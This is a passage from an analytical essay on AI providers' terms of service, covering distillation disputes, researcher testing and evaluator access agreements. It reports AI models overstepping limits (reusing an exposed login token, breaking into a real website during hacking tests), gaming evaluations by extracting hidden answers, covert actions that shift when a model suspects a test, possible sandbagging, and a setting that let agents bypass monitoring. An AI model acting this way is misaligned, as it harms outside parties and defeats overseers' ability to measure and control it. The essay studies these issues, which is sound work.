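When Henderson and Lemley wrote their article, model developers had enforced their terms by suspending some accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction. This still seems broadly true for distillation at the end of 2026. ITPro's *DeepSeek accused of training its models on OpenAI's content* and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) report that OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of breaking their terms. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have sued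 over it.

Anthropic instead took its complaint to governments and the rest of the industry. According to Fortune (2026), it said the distillation undermined American export controls and called for "rapid, coordinated action". Gizmodo noted that in a later round of accusations, Anthropic again did not accuse its Chinese competitors of anything definitively illegal.

One ordinary reason not to sue a company in China is the difficulty of collecting any money. Henderson and Lemley suggest another reason, which would also apply to suits against American defendants. AI developers collect huge amounts of text from other people's websites, sometimes despite those sites' terms. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging among other things that Anthropic had broken its user agreement by scraping the site. A developer facing such claims benefits if courts decide that federal law preempts them. If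 it sued a customer over its own terms, it would have to argue that federal law does not preempt contract claims like these. Winning on that point could help the websites suing it, which might hurt it more than losing the case against the customer.

Public records may also miss some disputes. Many providers' contracts send claims to arbitration, so an arbitrator could already have enforced one of these bans in private.

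#### Trade secrets

Some smaller AI companies have been more willing to sue. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot, accused its rival Pathway Medical of tricking the chatbot into revealing its hidden instructions. An article from the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy and Law described the suit as an early test of whether extracting data from a generative AI system is theft of trade secrets and a breach of contract. The suit would be an imperfect test of distillation, because OpenEvidence meant to keep the hidden instructions secret, unlike the answers it gives to users.

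Trade secret law appeals to providers because copyright law generally does not preempt it. However, it expressly allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by examining it. The law firm Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out that a distiller needs only ordinary API access and does not have to steal weights or break into a server.

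The Substack essay *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* sets out the provider's case. It argues that the freedom to reverse engineer protects people who own a product outright, while an API customer has access only on stated conditions. It adds that the federal trade secrets statute already treats electronic espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy as improper ways to get a secret.

The essay is more persuasive about fake accounts than about ordinary customers, because someone who lies to get access can't easily claim the freedom of an honest buyer. But the provider still has to identify a secret. Individual answers are unlikely to qualify, since the provider sends them to anyone who pays. The provider might argue that the secret is the pattern behind millions of answers, but a court could find that selling those answers gradually discloses the pattern. Henderson and Lemley also doubt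 that standard terms can forbid reverse engineering without raising the preemption problem again.

#### Fastcase and Alexi

A dispute between two legal-research companies more closely resembles a case over a competitive-use ban. Fastcase licensed its legal data to Alexi, a Canadian company. According to the law firm Proskauer (2025), Fastcase alleges that Alexi later used the data to train and run a public AI research product that competed with Fastcase's own, although the licence limited Alexi to an agreed purpose.

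Practice Source's *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* reports that Fastcase sued in the federal court in Washington on 26 November 2025, and that Alexi's founder denied wrongdoing. Fastcase had already ended the licence. Proskauer recounts that Alexi asked the court in December to restore its access while the case continued, and argued that using its AI models to write research memos was consistent with the agreement.

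Fastcase supplied data rather than a model's outputs. But much of that data consists of court decisions, which nobody can copyright, so Alexi might argue preemption. Fastcase could answer that its licence was an individual contract between two companies, which Alsup treated differently from mass terms.

#### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

The most important recent ruling on training a rival's AI involved copyright. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal-research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court decision. A start-up called ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a competing AI search tool. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, and the contractor took many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes.

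In September 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for Thomson Reuters. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the headnotes were original enough to be protected by copyright. She also held that ROSS's copying was not fair use, because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The trial court had found that ROSS infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. Thomson Reuters had also accused ROSS of interfering with a contract, but the appeal covered only the copyright questions.

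Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for misapplying the merger doctrine, which denies copyright when there are few ways to express an idea. The doctrine may well apply to a headnote that closely follows a judge's statement of the law. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the Third Circuit said explicitly that this was not a generative AI case, but that lawyers expect other litigants to test how far the reasoning goes.

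The ruling weakens one argument for preemption. Henderson and Lemley say that competitive-use bans take away a fair use right that developers claim for themselves, and that training a new model on an old one's output is the kind of transformative use those developers favour. In the Third Circuit, a company that trains a directly competing product on protected text may have no such right to lose. But people wrote Westlaw's headnotes, so the ruling does not give AI providers a copyright in their outputs. The company could still argue that it doesn't need fair use because there is no copyright to infringe.

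### A stranger trains on 100,000 outputs

Suppose a customer pays a provider $3,000 for 100,000 answers and posts them all on a public website. A developer that has never had an account with the provider downloads them and trains a chatbot on them. The provider loses $5 million in sales to the chatbot.

The provider would most like to sue the developer, which has the chatbot and the revenue. But the provider has no contract with the developer, and it has no copyright claim because it doesn't own the answers. Even *ProCD*, the strongest precedent for enforcing such terms, supports the developer here, because Easterbrook wrote that the licence would not affect someone who found a copy of ProCD's product on the street.

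The other possible claims are weak too. The developer did not enter the provider's computers, so laws against hacking don't apply. The answers were on a public website, so they were not secret. The provider could claim unjust enrichment, but Henderson and Lemley expect copyright law to preempt most such claims when they are based on copying.

ROSS also relied on an outside firm to prepare its training material. It lost because Thomson Reuters had a copyright, which Thomson Reuters could enforce whether or not ROSS had agreed to any contract terms.

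The customer did have a contract, but may not have broken it. OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers to use outputs to develop competing models, and this customer only posted them. Henderson and Lemley say that providers generally don't restrict the sharing of outputs, and conclude that even a customer who ran the queries for a rival would probably not be in breach. That is too generous to the customer under some current terms, because Anthropic and the maker of the chatbot Grok also forbid helping others to build competing products. Their terms would cover a customer who collected the answers at the rival's request. Posting text on a public website is much less clearly "helping" a stranger who uses it. The customer would be at more risk if they had labelled the collection as training data for chatbots.

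Even if the customer broke the contract and federal law does not preempt the claim, the provider still has to prove its loss. The $5 million is revenue, so the provider must first subtract what it would have spent to serve those buyers. Then it must show that the answers caused the lost sales. Without them, the developer might still have used other data to build a chatbot that was nearly as good. Or the buyers might have chosen the developer's chatbot because it was cheaper.

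If the customer bought nothing else, Anthropic could recover at most $3,000 for breach under its contract's liability cap. OpenAI's cap would impose the same limit unless OpenAI proved wilful misconduct. A provider would be unlikely to collect a large award from a graduate student anyway.

So the developer is probably not liable, and the customer owes little or nothing. The provider can close the customer's account, but the answers will stay online.

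But if the developer secretly paid the customer to collect the answers, knowing that the provider's terms prohibited this, the provider could sue the developer for interfering with its contract. The developer would argue that copyright law preempts that claim too.

The provider's position is strongest if the developer opened the accounts itself, under false names, and clicked to accept terms it planned to break. The provider would then have a contract with the company that profited, and a fraud claim like the one in *SAS*. Copyright law is less likely to preempt that claim, because fraud requires a false statement and copyright infringement does not. A liability cap may not protect the developer, because many states don't let a party limit liability for its own fraud by contract. Proving the loss would still be difficult.

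## What the terms mean for independent capability testing

Providers are unlikely to sue a university or a non-profit over a capability study, because the testers aren't selling a rival model and have little money to recover. But a provider can close the testers' account without going to court, and a thorough study can easily break one of the provider's rules.

### An elicitation study, step by step

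Suppose a university group wants to find out how much a hosted model could help a hacker. The group has 200 practice exercises in which the model must break into a small simulated network and retrieve a secret file. The table shows how the study might proceed and which terms could interfere with it.

| What the group does | Terms that could forbid it |
|---|---|
| Runs every exercise ten times with a script | Limits on automation; a few benchmark restrictions |
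| Asks for working attacks, and rewords requests that the model refuses | Usage policy |
| Gives the model hacking software and internet access | Usage policy; other companies' terms |
| Has a second company's model grade the attempts | The second company's usage policy; confidentiality rules for preview models |
| Trains another model on the successful attempts | Competitive-use ban |
| Publishes the scores, prompts and methods | Benchmark restriction; confidentiality rules |

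Most providers' terms should allow the 2,000 attempts if the group uses an API account. Fireworks AI's would not, because they ban benchmarking itself. With other providers, the main danger is that someone mistakes the traffic for distillation.

The usage policy is a bigger obstacle, since these policies commonly forbid customers from creating malware. Klyman notes that such bans generally apply only to prompts that try to generate the forbidden content. The group could therefore ask a model whether a program is malicious, but it might break the policy by asking the model to write malware, and only that second request would show what a hacker could get from the model.

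Testers face a related problem when a model refuses a request. A good tester rewords the request until the model cooperates, which is also how people jailbreak a model, or get round its safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms for popular systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited this. None of the seven developers studied had a comprehensive exemption for researchers.

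Going through an intermediary doesn't free testers from these restrictions. OpenRouter sells access to many companies' models through a single API, and customers need its approval to red-team them, or attack them to find weaknesses. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* explains that most model and provider terms do not support such testing. Approval usually takes five business days, and OpenRouter can refuse it. A customer who tests without approval may lose access to the whole platform, including every other model they were testing there.

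A model with tools can affect people outside the study. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models internet access during a hacking exercise so they could download software. According to OpenAI (2026), its GPT-5.6 Sol model reused a login token that another company's agent had left exposed. It also opened accounts with outside services and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. AISI had told the models which networks to attack but not explicitly how they could use the internet. If the university's test went wrong in the same way, the group might break outside services' terms or the law on computer misuse, and the model's provider could not excuse either breach.

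Usage policies generally allow a second model to grade the tested model's answers, even though it has to read the attacks to do so. But a company that uses the grades to improve its own model could break the competitive-use ban in the grader's terms. Google's preview terms also forbid disclosing a preview product's answers to third parties, which rules out sending them to another company for grading.

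The competitive-use ban matters most for training. The group might train a small open model on the successful attacks to see whether a weak model can learn the skill. If the provider bans only competing models, the group could argue that a research model that isn't for sale doesn't compete with anything. That argument wouldn't help under SpaceXSI's broader enterprise terms.

The group could instead fine-tune the tested model through the provider's own service, as OpenAI's exception for customising its models allows. But its training examples would be attacks, so the usage policy would apply again. Longpre and colleagues point out that outside researchers have used these services to remove a model's safeguards without being detected, so providers also have reason to watch them closely.

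Publishing the scores would break Luma's or Cognition's terms, but OpenAI and Anthropic list no such ban. The prompts and transcripts are harder to publish because they may contain working attacks. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators share as much as they can by default and let others repeat the test where feasible. A group that follows this advice too literally could give hackers instructions they can use.

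For this study, the usage policy is a much more serious problem than either clause aimed at competitors. A group testing a model's mathematics would ask harmless questions, so a benchmark restriction might be the only term that limited its work.

### How weak elicitation misleads

A group that skips the risky steps may get a score that is too low. If a model has a 20% chance of completing an exercise, it will usually fail a single attempt and look incapable. Over ten independent attempts, it will succeed at least once about 89% of the time, and a hacker may need only one success.

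Refusals also lower the score. A model that declines half the exercises looks weak, but someone who gets around the refusals will have access to its full capabilities. This is why AISI switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside organisations testing for hacking and biological risks have worked with models both with and without safeguards. Ordinary customers get only the version with safeguards.

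A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, worked with OpenAI to measure this in OpenAI's o3 model. They tracked how often o3 took covert actions, such as hiding that it had broken a rule. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed the parts of the model's reasoning in which it speculated about being in a test. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

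Those figures measure conduct rather than ability. But a model that behaves better when it suspects a test might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and a tester who can't check for this may underestimate the model's ability. Apollo's method required editing the model's reasoning, which ordinary API access does not allow. Even if a provider removed every restriction from its terms, an outside group with only that access could not repeat the experiment.

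Better access doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. METR, a non-profit that measures how well models work on their own, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) got very different estimates depending on how it treated those attempts:

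| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It thought the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions could affect how often a model cheats. A tester could check this by rewording the tasks and rerunning them, which means sending thousands more requests. Terms that limit the number or kind of requests therefore make an already uncertain measurement worse, though they didn't cause METR's difficulty.

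### Suspensions and fears

The best-documented suspension involves Reid Southen, an artist who tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted pictures. VentureBeat reported that Midjourney suspended his account after he shared images it had produced. According to Longpre and colleagues, the company suspended him repeatedly, without warning or explanation. He received no refunds and soon lost hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts.

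Southen is one of that paper's 23 authors, so this evidence is first-hand but not independent. He was also testing for copying, not capability.

Longpre and colleagues also knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection had suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. They were in a good position to know, but they withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check what the researchers had done or whether the companies had another reason to act. They found that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

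Their evidence of fear is weaker still, because it comes from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. Some researchers apparently waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Others chose milder prompts or showed their findings only to close contacts. The paper acknowledges that this sample was skewed because it left out anyone the terms had deterred entirely, which could make the problem look smaller than it was. But people campaigning for a safe harbour are also more likely than most to remember stories that support one.

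In 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. Many people in the field thought protection was needed, but the letter doesn't show how many of them had lost an account or dropped a project.

There is slightly more evidence for the legal fear. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit, it alleged that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. OpenAI was responding to a company that was already suing it, which is quite different from suing an academic, but a cautious university lawyer would still notice the allegation.

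Newer evidence is limited. In September 2024, OpenAI sent warnings to users who tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, including someone who managed AI bug bounties for Mozilla. OpenRouter currently threatens suspension in its written policy. Neither example shows how often researchers lose their accounts, and nobody seems to have counted. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, says in a policy brief that AI companies "often" block safety research through their terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. That is a fair description of the terms, but the published cases don't show that suspensions happen often.

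The terms may also influence which models researchers test. Longpre and colleagues found that most red-teaming work concentrated on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama 2, which people could test on their own computers without risking an account ban. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, only three of which METR produced without the developer's involvement. All three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have released many of their models' weights. But downloadable models are also cheaper to test and easier to inspect, and METR has good reasons to want a developer's cooperation, so the terms may explain only part of this pattern.

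In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, protection for the people who report them, and a shared system for sending reports to every company affected. The shared system matters because a trick that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others. But a researcher who reports it to several companies may be admitting to a breach of contract with each of them.

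### What evaluators accept in return for access

An evaluator can avoid much of this uncertainty by negotiating its own agreement, but usually gives up some control over publication. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies. In it, METR also asked people not to describe the work as an audit.

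OpenAI has since published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators. One excerpt allows an evaluator to publish non-commercial research only after submitting it to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing". It also treats a model's outputs as confidential if OpenAI has not released that version of the model by the proposed publication date. Waiting for the model's launch may not lift this restriction, because OpenAI may never release the exact version the evaluator tested. OpenAI is even less likely to release a version without safeguards, which is often the most informative one to test.

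A second, less restrictive excerpt lets researchers publish non-commercial work without approval if their results come from the publicly available version. Most of its confidentiality duties also end after two years, but trade secrets stay protected.

The approval requirement works much like a DeWitt clause, but METR got more in return for accepting it than Oracle's database customers, who got only the product everyone else could buy. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards, the model's raw reasoning, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. It could not have done the same study with an ordinary account.

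METR was unusually open about the conditions it accepted. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

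METR disclosed at the time that the same condition applied to its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's Lucas Sato said the cuts to the earlier GPT-5 report covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of them affected the conclusions.

OpenAI seems to have used its power lightly, at least with METR, but there are two reasons to be careful about relying on that. First, METR had only an informal understanding that OpenAI was checking just for confidential information. Second, OpenAI says its reviews also cover factual accuracy, and a company that disliked an evaluator's view of the risks could easily call it a factual error.

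The public also sees only published reports. METR (2026) says it shares information about unreleased models, including which developer it is working with, only with the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. This is sensible security, but if a developer blocked a report entirely, outsiders might never learn that anyone had done the evaluation.

Apollo Research says it has worked with all the leading developers to test models before release. OpenAI lists Apollo's report on the o1 model among the work it reviewed before publication, so Apollo appears to have accepted a similar condition for that report.

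AISI is part of the UK government, but companies still choose whether to give it access. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) promises AISI "priority technical access" to Google DeepMind's most advanced models. The memorandum lasts three years, is not legally binding, and includes no rules on publishing test results. Any such rules would have to be in a separate agreement. In August 2026, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reported that Britain had not announced any requirement for companies to submit models for testing before release.

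Some evaluators now work inside the companies. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. The employee found that changing one setting would let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring entirely, which nobody could have discovered through an API. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, but the two groups could not query the model involved.

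*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes both visits and proposes better terms for future ones. Under these terms, the developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluator would keep editorial control and tell readers whether any deletion affected the conclusions. The developer would also promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith work within the agreed scope.

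These terms would fix the main weakness in the OpenAI excerpts, because a developer could no longer block a conclusion by withholding approval. Developers may resist them for the same reason. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly committed to hosting evaluators in this way, but giving evaluators access doesn't settle who has the final say over the report.

### Which remedies lift the contract ban

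#### Voluntary safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues proposed two promises companies could make to good-faith researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue them and would waive any terms their research would otherwise break. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect their accounts and provide a proper appeal if it suspended one by mistake. Together these would lift the contract ban as far as the provider can. Neither would protect a researcher from criminal law or from claims by others, such as the owner of a website that a model broke into.

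Companies worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on how people behave, so anyone who broke the law or ignored the rules on disclosure would lose it. This works better for lawsuits than for suspensions, because a court can look back at what happened. A provider that sees an account asking for malware has to decide immediately, before it knows what the person will do with the answers. Longpre and colleagues also suggest letting universities or non-profits vouch for researchers in advance, which seems more practical for suspensions.

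The promises that existed in 2024 were much narrower. Anthropic and Meta protected only traditional security research, such as finding ways into other people's accounts, and reserved the sole right to decide whether someone had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its promise to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the paper, but left unclear what that covered. A study of a model's hacking ability would probably qualify, but one comparing its mathematical ability with a rival's might not.

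OpenAI now also has a programme that pays people who report certain safety problems. It covers a short list, including attacks in which hidden text takes over a user's AI agent. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. Some testing must also comply with other companies' terms. The programme helps people looking for particular faults, but a researcher who finds that a model solves 60% of a set of exercises has no fault to report.

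#### Researcher access programmes

Under an access programme, a company chooses researchers and gives them permission that other customers lack. For example, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to test models before release. A programme like this can lift the contract ban completely for the researchers it accepts, but it leaves the ban in place for everyone the company does not choose.

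Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants, and that some people never received an answer. This was only an impression, but a company has little reason to pick its harshest critics.

Companies have a legitimate security reason to be selective about outside testers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) consulted 39 experts for *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* and identified seven kinds of security risk from outside testing, including theft of the model and stolen login details. They found that developers restrict access because of security concerns, while evaluators lack the information they need. Google supported the project, which may have tilted the findings toward developers' concerns, but the incidents of July 2026 suggest that those concerns are real. In one, the testing company Irregular accidentally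 left its test environment connected to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI then promised to review how it handles requests for internet access and for lowered safeguards.

#### The US Copyright Office's decision

American copyright law creates a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets companies sue people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, which might include researchers who get around a model's safeguards. The Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years. One request was for research into bias in generative AI, and supporters asked the office to extend the exemption to other kinds of safety research.

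The Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office accepted that the research was important but found that the problems researchers had described came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201.

That reasoning holds for most of the evidence above. Midjourney didn't need copyright law to suspend Southen. An exemption would have removed one possible lawsuit but left the contract in force, so researchers lost less than it might seem when the Office refused it. They still face the risk under section 1201, though it is uncertain whether a model's tendency to refuse requests counts as a technical lock.

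#### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to overriding the terms. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused to sign.

Appendix 3.5 of the code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models. A signatory can skip this if it shows that the model is no more dangerous than one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searches properly and can't find a suitable evaluator. The appendix creates work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo, but it doesn't give uninvited researchers a right to test.

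A separate part of the code, on monitoring models after release, helps more people. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against those evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing the findings. The evaluators must follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

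This lifts the contract ban in practice for evaluators the company has selected, because it rules out lawsuits and suspensions. It also gives them a stronger right to publish than OpenAI's contract excerpts do. But the company publishes the selection criteria and assesses the applications, so the code shares the main weakness of access programmes. The code is also a commitment to regulators, so an evaluator who lost an account might have to persuade them to act. The lone researcher in Ohio, whom nobody has selected, is still subject to the standard terms.

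Evaluators also disagree with companies about how much access is enough. Apollo Research wants EU guidelines under which outside evaluators would normally get the same access as a company's own testers, including access to the model's raw reasoning and internal states.

Governments can avoid the contract problem by testing models themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, welcomed draft EU rules that would let the European Commission examine a model's weights and the computers it runs on. The Commission's access would come from the law, so a provider could not block it through its terms of service. Illinois instead requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Charnock and colleagues say the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, which may not involve testing what the model can do.

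## Rival AI developers testing each other's models

A rival developer can often test a model more thoroughly than an outside evaluator, because it has its own private tests and a comparable model to run them on. It is also the most obvious target of a competitive-use ban. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement, and then Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access because OpenAI had used Claude while preparing its own next model.

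### Anthropic withdraws OpenAI's access

WIRED first reported the cut-off on 1 August 2025, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5, and other outlets mostly repeated its reporting. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API and was systematically comparing Claude with its own models. The comparisons covered coding, creative writing, and responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation.

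Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, made a slightly different complaint, that OpenAI's technical staff had been using "our coding tools" ahead of the launch. He meant Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude. According to Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, he called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". The relevant term banned using Claude to build a competing product.

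OpenAI treated the complaint as if it were only about testing. Its chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, said it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI’s access to Claude* also quotes her as saying that OpenAI respected the decision but was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API.

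Nulty and Wong could both have been right, because at a company of OpenAI's size, some staff may well have programmed with Claude Code while others tested it. Any engineers who used it to write some of GPT-5's software were arguably using a rival's product to build their own, while any who only measured how well it did on a set of tasks would fit Wong's description. The Decoder and Crouse both describe the engineers' use of Claude Code as testing, but Nulty's statement is broad enough to cover ordinary programming too.

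Anthropic also said it would keep allowing access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations". Crouse and The American Bazaar describe this as a promise to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. These two accounts could both be true if Anthropic promised the access but did not explain how OpenAI would get it after the block.

The promise was weak in any case, because Anthropic's commercial terms have no exception for testing. Apart from updates Anthropic posts itself, changes to those terms must be in writing and signed by both sides, so a statement to a magazine doesn't amend them. OpenAI could argue that the statement counted as the "express approval" the ban allows for, since Anthropic doesn't specify what form an approval must take. But Anthropic could presumably withdraw its approval just as easily.

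Neither company seems to have announced what happened to OpenAI's access after that. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) quotes an interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "not perfectly good at preventing" some other companies from using its models internally. That suggests people at rival companies were still using Claude and that Anthropic still wanted to stop them. He did not name OpenAI in the quoted remark or distinguish testing from other uses.

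### The Windsurf and xAI cut-offs

Anthropic had already cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude, which the start-up's coding tool ran on, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company. The Decoder dates this to June 2025 and Brookings to April. June is more likely, because The Decoder was writing only about two months later, and April may be when the takeover talks were under way.

Windsurf lost most of its access to Claude mainly because of its expected sale to OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and added that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. He did not accuse Windsurf of breaking the terms. Brookings suspects that competition mattered more, because Anthropic was promoting Claude Code to the same customers. OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Its executives and key staff went to Google, and the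 rest of the company merged with Cognition, the maker of Devin.

Brookings also reports that Anthropic blocked xAI's access to Claude in January 2026. xAI's staff had been using Cursor, a coding app built largely on Anthropic's models, to help train and test xAI's own model. Claude was one of their tools for this work, not the model being tested.

xAI reached Claude through Cursor, but that would not have put it beyond Anthropic's terms. Those terms require a customer's users to comply with them too, and they forbid customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competitor. Anthropic could therefore have objected to Cursor's role even if xAI had never opened an account. There is less evidence about this case than about the other two, because Brookings does not quote either company on it.

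A contract term protecting tests would have helped OpenAI with its comparisons but not Windsurf or xAI, because neither was evaluating Claude.

### The joint evaluation of summer 2025

On 27 August 2025, less than four weeks after the cut-off, OpenAI and Anthropic published safety tests of each other's models. The companies ran the tests in June and July, according to heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, before their dispute became public, so the reports are not evidence that Anthropic had restored OpenAI's access. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* found the collaboration intriguing in light of the dispute.

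OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that run outside the model, such as filters, because these would have interfered with the tests. In most tests, OpenAI let the Claude models reason before they answered.

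OpenAI's main results were as follows.

| What OpenAI tested | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret from a user who tries to extract it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| Following the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini |
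| Avoiding hallucination, or stating false things as fact, without web browsing | The Claude models refused up to 70% of questions and were often wrong on the rest; o3 and o4-mini refused less but hallucinated more |
| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people to reach a goal | o3 and Sonnet 4 did best; o4-mini and Opus 4 with reasoning switched on did worse |

Anthropic looked for problems such as sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong), attempts at self-preservation, and willingness to help people do harm. It also tested for abilities that could undermine human oversight. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models, but had concerns about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

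According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than o3 to go along with harmful requests. The help they gave included detailed instructions for making drugs. None of the models from either company appeared seriously misaligned.

Both companies published results that favoured a competitor, which makes the reports more believable than an ordinary product comparison. The results still don't show which company's models were safer. OpenAI warned that exact comparisons would be unfair because each company knew its own models much better. Heise online adds that the two reports are not directly comparable because the companies used different procedures. OpenAI also designed difficult tests to find out what a model might attempt, not to estimate how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

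The test of conflicting instructions illustrates the problem. OpenAI replayed to Claude messages that people had written while attacking particular OpenAI models. The messages were chosen because they worked on OpenAI's models, so Claude's lead may partly reflect that selection. A fairer test would have given the attackers as much time with Claude.

The results were also somewhat out of date when they were published. ChatGPT ran on the four OpenAI models during the tests, but OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by then. Evaluating models after release can lead to improvements in later ones, but it comes too late to influence the decision to release the tested models.

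OpenAI needed only a public API and some relaxed safeguards to run the tests Anthropic had agreed to. The comparisons Anthropic later objected to also went through the API. Some covered creative writing and ordinary coding, which were harder to present as safety work, but others concerned safety. For the safety prompts, the main difference from the earlier tests seems to have been that Anthropic had not agreed to them.

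### A second exchange that fell through

The companies do not appear to have repeated the exercise in 2026, although they came close. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this in September. A Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, sets out the proposed terms. A legally binding agreement would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, to look for weaknesses and possible dangers. Both would have promised not to keep the other's data.

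The talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped the deal for unknown reasons, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article for investors that relies on a podcast's account. Ehsan suggests several possible obstacles:

- A tester could use the answers to distil the model.
- The results would show a competitor where the model breaks.
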